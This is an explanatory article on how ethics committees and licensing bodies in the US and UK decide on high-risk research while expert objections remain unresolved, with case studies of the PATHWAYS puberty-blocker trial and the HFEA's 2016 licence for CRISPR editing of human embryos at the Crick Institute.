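# Review procedures for high-risk research proposals with unresolved expert objections

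## Who approves risky research, and what they can decide

An ethics committee may have to decide on a risky study while one expert still objects to its method and the lead researcher has not produced a required training certificate. The committee can approve the study, approve it with conditions, postpone the decision or reject the study. Approval may put people in danger if the expert is right, but postponing may delay useful knowledge for months over an objection that further argument would not settle.

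High-risk proposals with unresolved expert objections arise in drug trials, embryo research, work on dangerous pathogens and, more recently, experiments on AI systems. Research that could seriously harm people generally needs permission from someone other than the researchers. In medicine and biology, regulators have set out in some detail who gives that permission and on what terms. The rules vary by country and field, but the same few roles recur.

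### The four roles

An ethics committee decides on ethical grounds whether a study may proceed. It is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee (REC) in the United Kingdom. The main US regulation on research with human subjects is the Common Rule, whose text appears in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The rule requires a committee to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no tie to the institution. A study that goes to a full meeting passes if a majority of the members present vote for it. A committee that turns a study down must give written reasons and let the researcher respond.

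UK committees have a comparable power to keep a study from starting. The Health Research Authority, the devolved administrations and the UK Ethics Committee Authority set out the current rules in the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026). A project that needs ethics review can start only after the committee gives a favourable opinion and every other relevant body has given its approval.

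Some kinds of research are unlawful without a licence from a public body called a licensing authority. For research on human embryos in the UK, that body is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). According to HFEA's *Applying for a research licence*, the applicant first obtains approval from an independent ethics committee and names a "person responsible", who supervises the work and is accountable for its compliance with the law. Peer reviewers then examine the application. If their reviews are satisfactory, inspectors visit the laboratory, and a Licence Committee decides whether to grant the licence based on the application, the reviews and the inspection report.

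Medicines regulators have a similar power over drug trials, and they can use it after a trial has begun. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose a clinical hold, which its *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend a running one. While a running trial is on hold, researchers may not give the drug to new recruits, and they normally take existing patients off it unless the FDA allows those patients to continue for their own safety.

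A funder decides whether to pay. Its refusal does not make a study unlawful, and the applicant may look for another backer, though for expensive work a refusal can be as final as a legal ban. The funder's and the ethics committee's decisions can also affect each other after a study starts. HHS's text of the Common Rule requires written procedures for promptly telling the head of the federal department or agency when a committee suspends or ends its approval.

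Expert reviewers advise the deciding body but do not make the decision. UK ethics committees call them referees. Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document*, a referee advises only on the issues that the committee puts to them, does not count towards the quorum and takes no part in the decision. The minutes record the advice. The Common Rule likewise lets a US committee invite outside specialists but gives them no vote. An expert's objection therefore cannot block a study, and neither can a single voting member who shares it, because approval needs only a majority.

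Advice can still strongly affect whether a project goes ahead. An HFEA application goes to inspection only if its peer reviews are satisfactory, so a reviewer who has no vote can hold up a project, though only the Licence Committee can refuse it.

One project may need several of these permissions because each body reviews only part of it and relies on the others for the rest. Under the UK policy, the quality of the science is a matter for the sponsor, the organisation that takes overall responsibility for the study, and for the experts who have reviewed it. The ethics committee is not expected to reconsider it. For drug trials, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK medicines regulator, has the primary legal responsibility for safety.

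UK policy leaves judgments about a trial's design largely to the sponsor, unless a weakness in the design changes the balance of risk and benefit for participants. This saves duplicated work, but a statistician who tells the ethics committee that a design is weak may be raising it with the wrong body. A US committee has less room to pass the objection on, because it must itself find that the procedures are consistent with sound research design.

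PATHWAYS, a UK trial of puberty-suppressing medication in children and young people with gender incongruence, illustrates how the permissions interact. The dates come from the Health Research Authority's *An update on the PATHWAYS TRIAL* (2026). An ethics committee and the MHRA approved the trial through a joint process on 6 November 2025. In February 2026 the MHRA raised concerns about it. The research team paused recruitment, although the approval formally stayed in place. The sponsor, King's College London, then proposed changes to the protocol (the document that sets out how the trial runs). Changes of that size needed fresh agreement from both the ethics committee and the MHRA.

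The MHRA asked independent experts on the Commission on Human Medicines for advice on participant safety and the proposed safeguards, then decided itself to agree the modified protocol, according to MHRA's *Update on the PATHWAYS clinical trial*. The ethics committee asked for more information on 7 May and gave a favourable opinion with further conditions on 18 June. Opponents challenged both rounds of approval in court, and Mr Justice Chamberlain rejected their challenge on 31 July in the High Court's *R (Bayswater Support Group) v Health Research Authority* (2026). Only then could the team begin recruiting with every necessary approval and no court case preventing it, according to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to the outcome of a legal challenge of the PATHWAYS Trial* (2026).

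### The four decisions

The clearest official account of what a committee can decide comes from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). *Approval of Research with Conditions* (2010) describes the options in terms of what the committee can conclude when it reviews the proposal. The guidance is not binding, but HHS still treats it as its general view.

| Decision | What the committee can conclude | What happens next |
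|---|---|---|
| Approve | The study meets every requirement for approval | Work may begin once any other permissions are in place |
| Approve with conditions | The study meets every requirement, provided the applicant does what the committee specifies | Someone whom the committee names checks the applicant's response; a first approval takes effect only when that person accepts it |
| Defer | The committee cannot yet tell whether the study meets one or more requirements | The applicant supplies changes or information, and the full committee reviews the study again |
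| Refuse | The study does not meet the requirements, or the committee cannot find that it does | The committee gives written reasons, and the applicant may respond |

The distinction that causes the most trouble is between approving a study with conditions and deferring it. HHS gives the example of a study in which recent aspirin use might raise the risk of bleeding. If the committee asks the researcher to clarify whether the study will exclude people who have taken aspirin in the past 14 days, it does not yet know how risky the study is and generally cannot approve it. If it instead instructs the researcher to exclude them, it has decided how to resolve the concern and knows what the study will look like once the researcher complies, so it can approve the study on that condition.

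Because the committee has already judged the proposal, checking whether a condition has been met can be fairly simple. An administrator can confirm that a sentence now appears in the protocol, but a condition that calls for medical or scientific judgement should go to someone with the right expertise, who may be an outside consultant. Deferral sends the whole proposal back to the full committee. The University of Rochester's *Deferred vs. Modifications to Secure Approval* says this second review can take two to eight weeks. The university's committees defer an application when it gives too little information, needs substantial changes, or contradicts itself so often that members cannot tell what the research involves.

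A committee can also approve part of a proposal and defer the rest. In another example from HHS, a researcher wants to enrol people aged 12 to 65, including pregnant women, but gives too little information about including children and pregnant women. The committee may let the study begin with adults who are not pregnant, as long as that smaller study would be scientifically valid on its own.

The British categories do not match these exactly. The *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* lists a favourable opinion, a favourable opinion subject to conditions, and an unfavourable opinion for "significant and unresolved ethical issues", but not deferral. A committee that needs further information or clarification gives a conditional opinion and confirms it later. The policy also mentions a "provisional opinion", which the chair, a sub-committee or a member of staff may make final.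 In the PATHWAYS case, the full committee asked for information in May and a sub-committee of named members made the decision in June. Under the American guidance, the full committee would have had to meet again if it needed the answers before it could judge the study. The University of St Andrews' *Review outcomes* tells applicants to health service committees that a request for information or a conditional approval is common.

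In the case at the start of this section, the missing certificate looks easier to deal with than the expert's objection. HHS lists a "certificate of ethics training" among the documents that a committee may require as a condition of approval. A committee can write a condition to address the objection only if it knows what change would answer it.

### Five kinds of objection

What an objection alleges largely settles which body should deal with it and what could answer it. Most of the objections that reviewers raise to risky research fall under one of these headings:

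- The risk is too high: a drug may cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction, yet the researchers plan to dose every volunteer at the same time.
- The design cannot answer the question: a trial meant to show that a treatment works has no comparison group, so nobody could tell its effect from natural recovery.
- The work is not feasible: the drug will not stay chemically stable until the end of the testing programme.
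- The risky method is unnecessary: a project asks for human embryos although the researchers could reach its aims without them.
- The team is not competent: a doctor plans to take liver biopsies and has not shown that the hospital allows him to perform them.

The risk and feasibility examples come from the FDA's published reasons for clinical holds. The embryo example reverses a question that the HFEA asks its peer reviewers, who must also say whether the project needs the number and types of embryos requested. The biopsy example adapts one from HHS in which the committee approves the study on condition that the doctor supplies the document.

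Some objections can stop research only at certain stages. The FDA may halt a drug trial at any phase if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the investigators lack the training and experience to run it. From Phase 2 onwards, it may also halt a trial whose design is "clearly deficient" for its stated objectives. Phase 1 trials, the first in humans, mostly test safety and dosage, which may be why the FDA gives their designers more latitude.

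The headings also overlap. A design that cannot answer its question exposes people to risk without benefit, so an objection to the design is also an objection to the risk whenever the risk is more than trivial. An objection that the method is unnecessary can succeed even when the risk is modest, because the reviewer needs only to identify a safer way to obtain the same knowledge. The applicant can respond by showing that the safer method would not produce the same knowledge, but a committee without a specialist in the field will struggle to judge that disagreement. Competence is the only heading under which a certificate may help, though not having one is weak evidence that a researcher lacks the skill.

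### Why objections stay open

An open objection is a criticism that the reviewer has not withdrawn when the committee decides. Sometimes it stays open only for procedural reasons. Reviewers often advise once, on the version of the proposal they received. In the UK, the referee answers the committee's questions, the applicant replies to the committee, and the chair, a sub-committee or a member of staff may check that reply. The reviewer may never learn how the applicant responded or be asked whether the response was good enough. There is also little time for a long correspondence, since the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* gives a committee 30 days to reach a first outcome and 10 more after any further information arrives. An objection left open only for these reasons may not reflect a continuing disagreement, and the committee can find out by asking the reviewer again.

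Objections caused by missing evidence are harder to resolve. *Puberty blockers clinical trial paused after 'new concerns' from regulator* (Murphy-Johns, 2026) reports that the MHRA wanted a minimum age of 14 for the PATHWAYS trial, which would have admitted children from 10, and cited the "unquantified risk" of "long-term biological harms". The revised protocol set minimum ages of 11 for participants registered female at birth and 12 for those registered male, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Minimum age set for puberty blockers trial*. It also defined more clearly when a participant must stop treatment because of effects on bone health, cognition or vaginal bleeding. Four months of discussion could not produce long-term data on children, but the regulator and the sponsor could change who would face the unknown risk and how soon doctors would act on signs of harm. These changes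 partly met the objection, and the trial went forward with the long-term question still unanswered.

Other objections persist because the experts disagree about values as well as facts. The MHRA's chief executive told staff in *CEO update on the Pathways clinical trial* (2026) that the case was "both a complex medical-scientific issue and a societal debate". Two specialists can agree on the likelihood of a harm and still disagree, in a way more data would not resolve, about whether a child should bear that risk partly for the sake of future patients.

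This is much of the reason for separating advice from decisions and for including lay people on the body that decides. It does not justify a committee in dismissing a technical criticism as a difference of values, because most serious objections involve both. A reviewer who calls a risk "unreasonable" is both estimating how large it is and judging whether people should take it. A toxicologist may know far more than anyone else in the room about the size of the risk, but has no special authority on whether people should take it.

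## How a licensing committee weighs an objection: the 2016 embryo-editing licence

On 14 January 2016 the HFEA allowed scientists at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit the genes of human embryos. One of the two expert reviewers had been unable to support the work, and nothing in the published record suggests that this reviewer later changed their mind. HFEA's *Licence Committee* (2016) contains both the minutes and the inspection report, so readers can follow most of the reviewers' criticisms from the first review to the decision.

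The applicant was Kathy Niakan, the person responsible for the project. Her laboratory already had a licence, due to expire on 26 March 2016, to study donated IVF embryos and derive stem cells from them. She asked the HFEA to renew it and to add new work, above all the use of CRISPR-Cas9. In this technique, a short strand of RNA guides an enzyme, Cas9, to a chosen gene, and the enzyme cuts it. The cell often repairs the cut imperfectly, and the error can disable the gene.

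Niakan wanted to disable genes one at a time to find out which ones an early human embryo needs. As a proof of concept, she would begin with OCT4, a gene she thought likely to play a role. She would then move on to genes that are active in human embryos but not in mouse embryos. Her team would refine the method in human stem cells before using it on embryos, and check the edited embryos for cuts in the wrong places.

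### From the first review to the meeting

Both reviewers asked for more information, particularly about the gene editing. The first reviewer questioned whether the team would use zygotes, the single cells that form at fertilisation, whether the zygotes would be normal and whether there would be enough of them. Editing works best in a zygote because every later cell can then inherit the change. If scientists edit an embryo that has already divided, some of its cells may keep a working copy of the gene, which makes the result hard to interpret.

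The second reviewer asked whether the design used as few embryos as possible and why so few seemed to survive freezing and thawing. This reviewer also raised the stage of the embryos and the team's experience with the proposed techniques. One of the two reviewers (the inspectors did not say which) wanted more information before accepting that the project needed human embryos at all.

Niakan replied to both. The first reviewer then amended one section of the review, and Niakan replied to the amendment too. HFEA staff sent the reviewers her replies and told the committee that, in their opinion, she had "broadly addressed" the first reviewer's concerns and dealt with the second reviewer's main ones. They added that the first reviewer's questions about feasibility were important but did not necessarily affect whether the research was "necessary or desirable", a phrase from the legal test.

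Four more papers arrived too late for the committee's usual pack, and the members agreed to consider them. Two were email exchanges, from the day before the meeting, in which Niakan clarified the background. The other two contained the second reviewer's comments on her reply. The committee's list of papers includes nothing from the first reviewer after Niakan's second reply. That reviewer may have been satisfied, unpersuaded or finished with the task.

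The HFEA's present rule is that reviews must be satisfactory before an inspection, but this application reached the committee even though the first reviewer refused to support the work. The committee's four members included a bishop and the chair, Andy Greenfield, whom the House of Commons (2017) later listed as a programme leader at the Medical Research Council's Harwell Institute. At least one member was therefore a working scientist, which matters when a committee has to choose between two experts' views of a laboratory technique.

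### What the law asks

An embryo research project must pass three main legal tests. It must serve a purpose listed in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, and it must need to use embryos. The HFEA must also consider each activity "necessary or desirable" for that purpose, according to the explanatory notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008), which amended the earlier law. Lord Prior of Brampton, answering for the Department of Health, summarised the tests this way in an exchange in UKPOL's *Lord Alton of Liverpool* (2016).

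The purposes are broad, and include learning about serious disease, treating infertility and developing better contraception. The Crick committee found that the project served three of them: developing treatments for serious disease, increasing knowledge about how embryos develop, and promoting advances in the treatment of infertility. For two of these, the committee relied on benefits that might come "in the long term". "Necessary or desirable" is also a generous standard, since research can be desirable without being necessary.

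The requirement that the use of embryos be necessary is stricter. The committee found that the project met it because Niakan planned to study gene products that mouse embryos lack at the same stage, and because stem cells could not reproduce everything that happens in an early embryo. Members also had to be satisfied that the premises and the person responsible were suitable and that the project involved no prohibited activity. No licence can allow scientists to keep an embryo beyond 14 days of development or place an edited one in a woman.

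None of these tests expressly concerns whether an experiment is likely to work. A new method can change how many embryos a project uses and whether it still needs them, and both reviewers had asked about the embryos. So a commentary in BioNews, which covers genetics and fertility, was too quick to argue that the renewal "should therefore never have been in doubt" because CRISPR was plainly useful for the listed purposes and Niakan "might as well have applied to use a new sort of test tube".

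### Four fates of an objection

A licensing committee can deal with an objection in four ways. The objection is answered if the applicant's reply satisfies the committee. It is outweighed if the committee accepts that the objection has some force but finds stronger reasons on the other side. It is legally irrelevant, even if correct, when it has no bearing on any test the committee must apply. It remains unresolved if the committee decides the application without settling it.

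| Objection | Raised by | What the HFEA did with it | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project may not need human embryos | One reviewer | The committee found that mouse embryos and stem cells could not replace them | Answered |
| The design may use too many embryos | Second reviewer | The committee accepted Niakan's estimates for each step | Answered |
| Too few embryos survive thawing | Second reviewer | Staff discussed it with the clinic that donated them and were satisfied | Answered |
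| The team lacks experience with the techniques | Second reviewer | Staff accepted Niakan's reply, and the committee found her suitably qualified | Answered |
| RNA interference may be a better method | Second reviewer | The committee judged CRISPR more promising | Outweighed |
| Embryos at the right stage may be too scarce | Both reviewers | The committee said that this should not affect its decision | Legally irrelevant |
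| The embryos may not be normal, and the work does not merit support | First reviewer | Staff thought the concerns broadly addressed; the committee made no separate finding | Left standing |

The labels are an interpretation of the file, because the committee did not sort the objections itself. "Answered" means only that a reply satisfied the HFEA, not necessarily the reviewer. The finding on experience, for example, cited Niakan's general qualifications, which were a relevant scientific background, more than two years of practical experience and a certificate for HFEA training. Her plan to work with Crick colleagues who had already edited mouse embryos gave more specific reassurance.

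Niakan already planned to use RNA interference alongside CRISPR, so the dispute was over whether it should replace CRISPR. RNA interference leaves the gene intact and blocks the messages the cell makes from it, which usually reduces the gene's effect without abolishing it. According to the HFEA minutes, the committee thought that CRISPR had proved highly efficient and precise in other studies and offered the better chance of success.

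The members also took the suggestion as a sign that the reviewer supported using such techniques to study genes in human embryos. They could fairly infer that the reviewer supported the aim, but not that the reviewer endorsed the method in the application, having proposed a different one. The committee's comparison of the two techniques was the better reason for going ahead.

Lord Alton of Liverpool, a member of the House of Lords, believed that the committee had overruled its reviewers. He asked which of their points it had considered irrelevant and which it thought Niakan had failed to address. The government replied that the HFEA would not add to the reasoning in its minutes (*Human Embryo Experiments*, 2016, on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records). A later answer to Lord Alton, which UKPOL also carries, confirmed that the committee may accept or reject a reviewer's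 recommendations.

The HFEA could still have explained itself better. It could have answered most of Lord Alton's question by adding one sentence to the minutes on whether the first reviewer remained opposed and why the committee disagreed. Without that sentence, an outsider cannot tell whether the committee rejected the reviewer's overall judgement or assumed that Niakan's replies had dealt with it.

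### Should feasibility have counted?

There is a good case for setting feasibility aside. First attempts in biology often fail, and a licensing authority that approved only likely successes would block much worthwhile research. If suitable zygotes never arrived, the team would have no embryos to edit or destroy. The loss would be mostly money and time, which are matters for the institute and its funders.

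Besides a shortage of embryos, the reviewers worried that an experiment could use up its embryos and still fail because they were damaged, abnormal or at the wrong stage. According to the HFEA inspection report, the laboratory received 736 embryos in the three years before the application and thawed 367, of which only 118 (about one in three) were good enough for research.

A shortage can also waste embryos if a team starts with too few to reach a conclusion. Niakan acknowledged in her application that the number of embryos in an earlier study of gene activity had limited that study's statistical power. The HFEA's principles require research centres to use embryos only where there is "a clear scientific justification" and no viable alternative. A team that could not obtain enough suitable embryos would struggle to meet that standard, however desirable its results might be.

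The laboratory had 421 embryos in storage at the end of 2014, and The Independent reported that the researchers expected to use about 30 or 40 edited embryos. If one thawed embryo in three was usable, they would have to thaw roughly 90 to 125. The stock was large enough if it contained enough zygotes, but the reviewers doubted that it did, and the inspectors gave no breakdown of the stock by stage.

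The committee still took some account of feasibility. Immediately after setting it aside, the members noted that Niakan had a clear step-by-step plan, with an estimate of the embryos needed at each step and no step starting until the earlier results were in. They referred to the plan again when they found the number of embryos justified and when they chose the length of the licence. Such a plan is a sensible response to doubtful feasibility because a failure at the first step uses relatively few embryos.

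The decision was therefore easier to defend than the committee's stated reason for it. The members could have said that the supply of zygotes was uncertain and that the plan limited what would be lost if the reviewers were right. That reasoning would have supported making the plan binding. The committee relied on the plan but did not make it a condition of the licence, so the team could move from one step to the next without the HFEA's approval.

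### Ethics approval and the terms of the licence

The inspectors found one major problem when they visited on 20 October 2015. A research ethics committee had approved the laboratory's existing work but not the new activities. Niakan said the committee had told her to wait for the HFEA's decision before applying for ethics approval, but the HFEA expected to see that approval before it granted a licence.

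After several discussions the ethics committee agreed to accept an application. It received one on 11 December and promised to consider it within 35 days, a period that ended the day after the HFEA's meeting. The HFEA's legal adviser told the members that they could adjourn or, if they were inclined to approve the application, renew the licence with an extra condition. They chose the condition. The terms in the HFEA minutes were these:

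- The licence would run for three years.
- The team could not begin any of the additional activities until an appropriate ethics committee had approved them and HFEA staff had acknowledged the evidence.
- The Licence Committee would see the information and data that the project had to submit each year.
- Any later application or renewal for the project would come back to the Licence Committee.

The condition on ethics approval fitted the problem well because everyone knew what was missing, who could supply it and which activities had to wait for it, while the work that already had approval could continue. The inspectors handled a smaller problem less formally. One incubator in a shared room had no lock, and they accepted Niakan's promise not to use it until she had told them a lock was in place.

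A health minister told Parliament, in an answer published on Parallel Parliament, that the law does not require ethics approval before the HFEA grants a licence, although the authority's guidance says it should be in place. By his count, the HFEA had attached a condition similar to the Crick's to all three licences it granted in 2012 and to one of the 15 it granted in 2015. All 12 licences granted in 2013 and 2014 had ethics approval from the start.

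If the Licence Committee had adjourned until the ethics review was complete, the project's old licence would have expired first. On 26 April, a month after the expiry date, gene editing had still not begun. The HFEA was waiting for confirmation that the team had made the ethics committee's changes to the patient information and consent forms, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. HFEA staff had earlier judged the forms satisfactory, but the Licence Committee had asked the ethics committee to look carefully at whether they covered gene editing, and that review led to the changes.

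The HFEA rarely refuses a research licence outright. It granted 158 and refused four between 2004 and 2014, according to figures on Parallel Parliament, though the yearly totals there do not match those in the minister's answer about ethics approval. Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2023) includes a later statement that the Licence Committee had rejected no research application since March 2011.

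The HFEA's explanation, in the answer on UKPOL, is that it works with applicants to develop their proposals and resolve problems before the committee meets. The Crick file fits this, since most of the argument took place in writing before the meeting. But a committee that approved every application it received would have the same record. Figures for applications that scientists withdrew or substantially rewrote would help distinguish the two explanations, but the parliamentary answers do not include them.

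### Did the reviewers' fears come true?

The team obtained enough embryos for its first experiment. It edited 41 embryos, close to the number the press had reported in advance, to turn off OCT4, a key gene and the first on Niakan's list. The researchers then compared the edited embryos with normal ones. HFEA's *Genome editing research shows value of embryo donation* describes the results, which appeared in *Nature* in 2017.

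The results also supported the committee's finding that human embryos were necessary. Without OCT4, most of the human embryos failed to develop properly into a blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that forms about five days after fertilisation. Mouse embryos without the gene do form one, so researchers would have missed this difference if they had studied only mice.

The reviewers' fear about supply did not come true for the step that mattered most in 2016. One successful experiment does not show that they were wrong to raise it, because they were also asking about a longer programme involving several genes. Feasibility still mattered, because if the team had run out of usable zygotes halfway through, the embryos already edited might have yielded no clear answer.

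The choice of CRISPR over RNA interference looks less straightforward in hindsight. In 2021 Niakan's group reported that editing OCT4 had sometimes caused larger, unintended changes to the chromosome around the gene, which can make it harder to attribute an embryo's failure to the loss of one gene. The committee could not have known the extent of the problem in 2016, and RNA interference has a drawback too, since it may leave the gene partly active. Still, the case for keeping a second method in the project, as Niakan had proposed, was stronger than the committee's comparison suggested.

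### When the HFEA asked for the evidence first

The HFEA took a different approach to mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe disease. To prevent this, doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, either before fertilisation (maternal spindle transfer) or just after it (pronuclear transfer). Parliament passed regulations allowing both techniques in 2015.

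Even after Parliament gave permission, the HFEA took no applications from clinics until an expert panel was satisfied with the evidence. The panel had been reviewing the science since 2011. It asked researchers to test the techniques on normally fertilised human eggs and compare the resulting embryos with ordinary IVF embryos. It also wanted to know how much faulty mitochondrial DNA the transfer carried over and whether that small amount could multiply later.

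In November 2016 the panel recommended cautious use for patients who were likely to pass on a serious disease and had no acceptable alternative. The HFEA agreed in December to consider applications. It had licensed the Crick project that January and had explicitly declined to let doubts about feasibility affect the decision.

The different treatment makes sense because failure had such different consequences. If an edited research embryo developed badly, the scientists learned something or lost an embryo, which the law barred them from placing in a woman, whereas a child might live with the result if mitochondrial donation went wrong. The safety of mitochondrial donation therefore depended on whether it worked, and the panel had good reason to ask for experiments before any patient applied. Waiting also did harm, since some of the women who could have used the treatment were growing too old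 to have children.

By June 2023 the HFEA had allowed only one centre, in Newcastle, to perform pronuclear transfer, according to Parallel Parliament. *First UK Babies Born after "Three-Person IVF"*, in Biopolitical Times, gave an early count of fewer than five births, with approval for 32 patients. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight births in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and all eight babies were healthy at birth. Five had no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA, and the other three had levels well below those that usually cause disease. Doctors are following the children's development, partly because the carry-over of faulty DNA that had worried the panel occurred in those three.

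## When an open objection prevents approval

The HFEA approved the Crick project without stating whether its first reviewer still opposed the work. US ethics committees have a more explicit rule for when an objection prevents approval. A committee may approve a study with conditions only if it can already make every finding the regulations require, assuming the researcher meets the conditions.

A committee that cannot make one of the required findings must not approve the study, whether the study is new or already running. This rule appears in the 2010 guidance on conditional approval from HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), last reviewed in June 2026. OHRP uses "must" in this rule, a word it reserves for what the regulations require.

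The committee makes the findings, so it can approve a proposal while an expert's objection remains open. Suppose a statistician warns that a trial of 120 patients is too small to detect the treatment's likely benefit. The members may decide that the statistician has underestimated that benefit and approve the trial over the objection. If they agree with the statistician and know that 200 patients would be enough, they can approve the trial on the condition that it enrolls 200. If they cannot tell whether the statistician is right, or if they agree that 120 is too few but do not know how many would be enough, they cannot approve the trial yet.

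### What the committee must find

Section 111 of the Common Rule (45 CFR 46.111), reproduced in HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), lists the current findings. Eight can apply to a study that goes to a full meeting, and research on children, prisoners or pregnant women may need additional findings. The right-hand column below is an interpretation, though OHRP's examples support it for the two findings on risk and the first finding on consent.

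| The committee must find that | How an objection to the method can affect the finding |
|---|---|
| The study minimises risk by using sound research design, avoiding unnecessary exposure and, where appropriate, relying on procedures that participants are already having for their care | Directly, if the design is unsound or a safer method would do |
| The risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge | A study that cannot answer its question produces little knowledge to justify its risks |
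| The selection of participants is fair | Only if the flaw concerns who takes part |
| Researchers will seek informed consent | A change of purpose or procedure changes what participants need to know |
| Researchers will document consent, unless the committee properly waives this | Rarely |
| The researchers will monitor the data well enough to keep participants safe, where appropriate | If they would notice signs of harm too late |
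| The study protects privacy and confidentiality, where appropriate | Only if the flaw concerns how the researchers collect or handle data |
| Extra safeguards protect participants who are vulnerable to pressure | Only if the method relies on such participants |

The first finding required for approval is that the study minimises risk by using procedures "consistent with sound research design", which is a lower standard than using the best design available. A committee can therefore approve a harmless questionnaire even if a critic would have designed it better. When a study could injure people, the same criticism is harder to dismiss, because if a safer design has the same scientific value, the original exposes participants to unnecessary risk.

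An objector can also challenge the second finding, for which the committee weighs the study's own risks against the expected benefits to participants and science, leaving aside the long-range effects of applying the results. The Crick committee said that a possible shortage of embryos should not affect its decision. A US committee reviewing a risky drug trial could not disregard a shortage of patients in the same way, because a trial that recruits too few people may put them at risk without producing any knowledge.

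### Questions that block approval and instructions that allow it

In OHRP's aspirin example, a review board cannot approve a study while it is still asking whether recent aspirin users will be excluded, but it can approve the study if it requires their exclusion. Aspirin permanently disables platelets, which help blood clot, but platelets live for only about ten days. The board can therefore easily set a suitable requirement, because excluding anyone who has taken aspirin in the past 14 days leaves enough time for the body to replace the affected platelets.

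OHRP also lets a committee make approval depend on the researcher confirming an assumption, for example that the study excludes children. The committee could likewise require the researcher to confirm that the study excludes anyone who has taken aspirin in the past 14 days. Unlike with the question that blocks approval, the committee has already decided what the answer must be. If the researcher cannot confirm it, the approval never takes effect.

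OHRP treats consent in the same way. In a trial that randomly assigns patients to one of two operations, the committee may need to know when the researcher will ask them to take part. If the committee only asks the researcher for this information, it cannot approve the trial yet, because it cannot determine whether patients will have a proper chance to decide. It can approve the trial if it requires the researcher to seek consent at an outpatient visit at least a week before surgery.

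A condition can leave some choices to the researcher as long as every permitted choice would be acceptable. In one HHS example, a study uses contrast material, which makes organs easier to see on a scan. The committee may specify the exact agents and doses. It may instead require the researcher to describe the type and amount of a standard material and have a radiologist confirm that its use is medically appropriate. The second approach works because the remaining decision is routine for a specialist and does not affect whether the committee can approve the study.

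Other questions are harder to turn into instructions. Suppose a trial would give its control group a placebo instead of an available treatment for a serious illness. If the committee asks the researcher to justify this, it generally cannot approve the trial until it has the answer, because it does not know whether the risks are necessary or reasonable. The committee could order the researcher to give the control group the existing treatment, but that would create a different trial. The new trial would compare two active treatments and would probably need more patients, because the difference between the treatments is likely to be smaller.

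In another HHS example, a committee requires a new hypothesis and a new study design to match it. The committee must see the revised proposal before it can approve the study, because the change affects the risks, whether they are justified, and consent, since people need to know what the study is trying to discover. The same three findings are in doubt when a proposal does not describe what will happen to the control group.

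An expert's objection is easiest to meet with a condition of approval when it concerns a detail, such as a dose or an exclusion. If the expert thinks the study addresses the wrong question or makes the wrong comparison, the committee will usually have to defer the study. The committee can find out which kind of objection it faces by asking the expert what change would be enough. If the expert can name one and the committee agrees, it can often approve the study on that condition.

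A weakness of the rule is that the outcome depends partly on what the committee knows. A committee with a blood specialist can write the aspirin condition at once, while one without may have to defer the same study and ask the researcher. Members may also be tempted to guess at an instruction to avoid the delay of a second full review. The rule prevents a committee from approving a study it does not understand, but it offers less protection against a precise instruction that is wrong.

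### Approving only the undisputed part

When an objection affects only one part of a study, the committee may be able to approve the rest and defer that part. HHS requires the approved part to be scientifically valid and to meet every requirement even if the researcher never receives permission for the deferred part.

In OHRP's example, the committee lacks information about children and pregnant women, so it approves the research only for other adults, for one year. The researcher can enrol children and pregnant women once the committee has made the extra findings about them.

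The first part of a study must be valid alone, so a committee cannot use partial approval to start a study that it hopes to repair later. If the researcher had counted on teenagers to provide enough participants, the committee would need to check that the adults alone could give a useful answer. It also could not let a researcher begin treating patients while the control group was still in dispute if the results would mean nothing without a comparison. Partial approval suits an objection to including one group of people or one optional procedure, but it rarely helps when the objection is to the comparison on which the whole study depends.

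### Majority votes and recorded dissent

A committee can make its findings over some members' dissent because approval needs only a majority of those present. OHRP and FDA's *Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings* (2017) explains how to count that majority. A committee of 15 needs eight members for a quorum. If only eight attend, five votes are enough to approve a study, even if the other three members strongly object.

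An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because approval requires a majority of the members present, not just of those who vote. If all 15 members attend, a study with seven votes for, two against and six abstentions fails. Absent members cannot vote. The others may consider an absent member's emailed objection but cannot count it as a vote, so an absent specialist is in much the same position as an outside reviewer.

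The quorum rules do not guarantee that anyone at the meeting can assess a technical objection. The HHS text requires every committee to have at least one scientific and one non-scientific member, but only the non-scientific member has to be present for a vote. A committee would be unwise to vote on a disputed method without hearing from someone who understands it, but the Common Rule allows it to do so.

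A committee member who opposes a study but is outvoted could still ask officials at the research institution to block it. The officials can block a study that the committee has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has not.

The minutes must show:

- who attended;
- what the committee decided;
- how many members voted for, against and abstained;
- why the committee required changes or refused a study;
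- what members said about any disputed issues and how they resolved them.

OHRP and FDA have cited committees for inadequate minutes, and their examples of poor practice include minutes that record only that a motion "passed unanimously". The minutes show how many members opposed a study, but they do not have to record how each member voted.

The duty to record disputes in the minutes does not always cover objections from outside reviewers. OHRP and FDA define these disputes as issues that cause controversy among the members during the meeting, so the minutes do not have to mention a reviewer's serious objection if no member takes it up. The committee must keep any scientific evaluation that accompanied the proposal, so the objection may remain in the files without any explanation of why the committee was not persuaded.

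Even when members argue about an objection, they may resolve it by voting. The Common Rule requires the committee to give its reasons for requiring changes or refusing a study, but not to explain an approval beyond summarizing the dispute. Federal inspectors can read these records for at least three years after the research ends, but the committee does not have to publish them under the rule. The HFEA's published minutes left questions about the Crick reviewers unanswered, but they gave outsiders more information than a US committee would have had to provide.

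### Who has to act while a question is open

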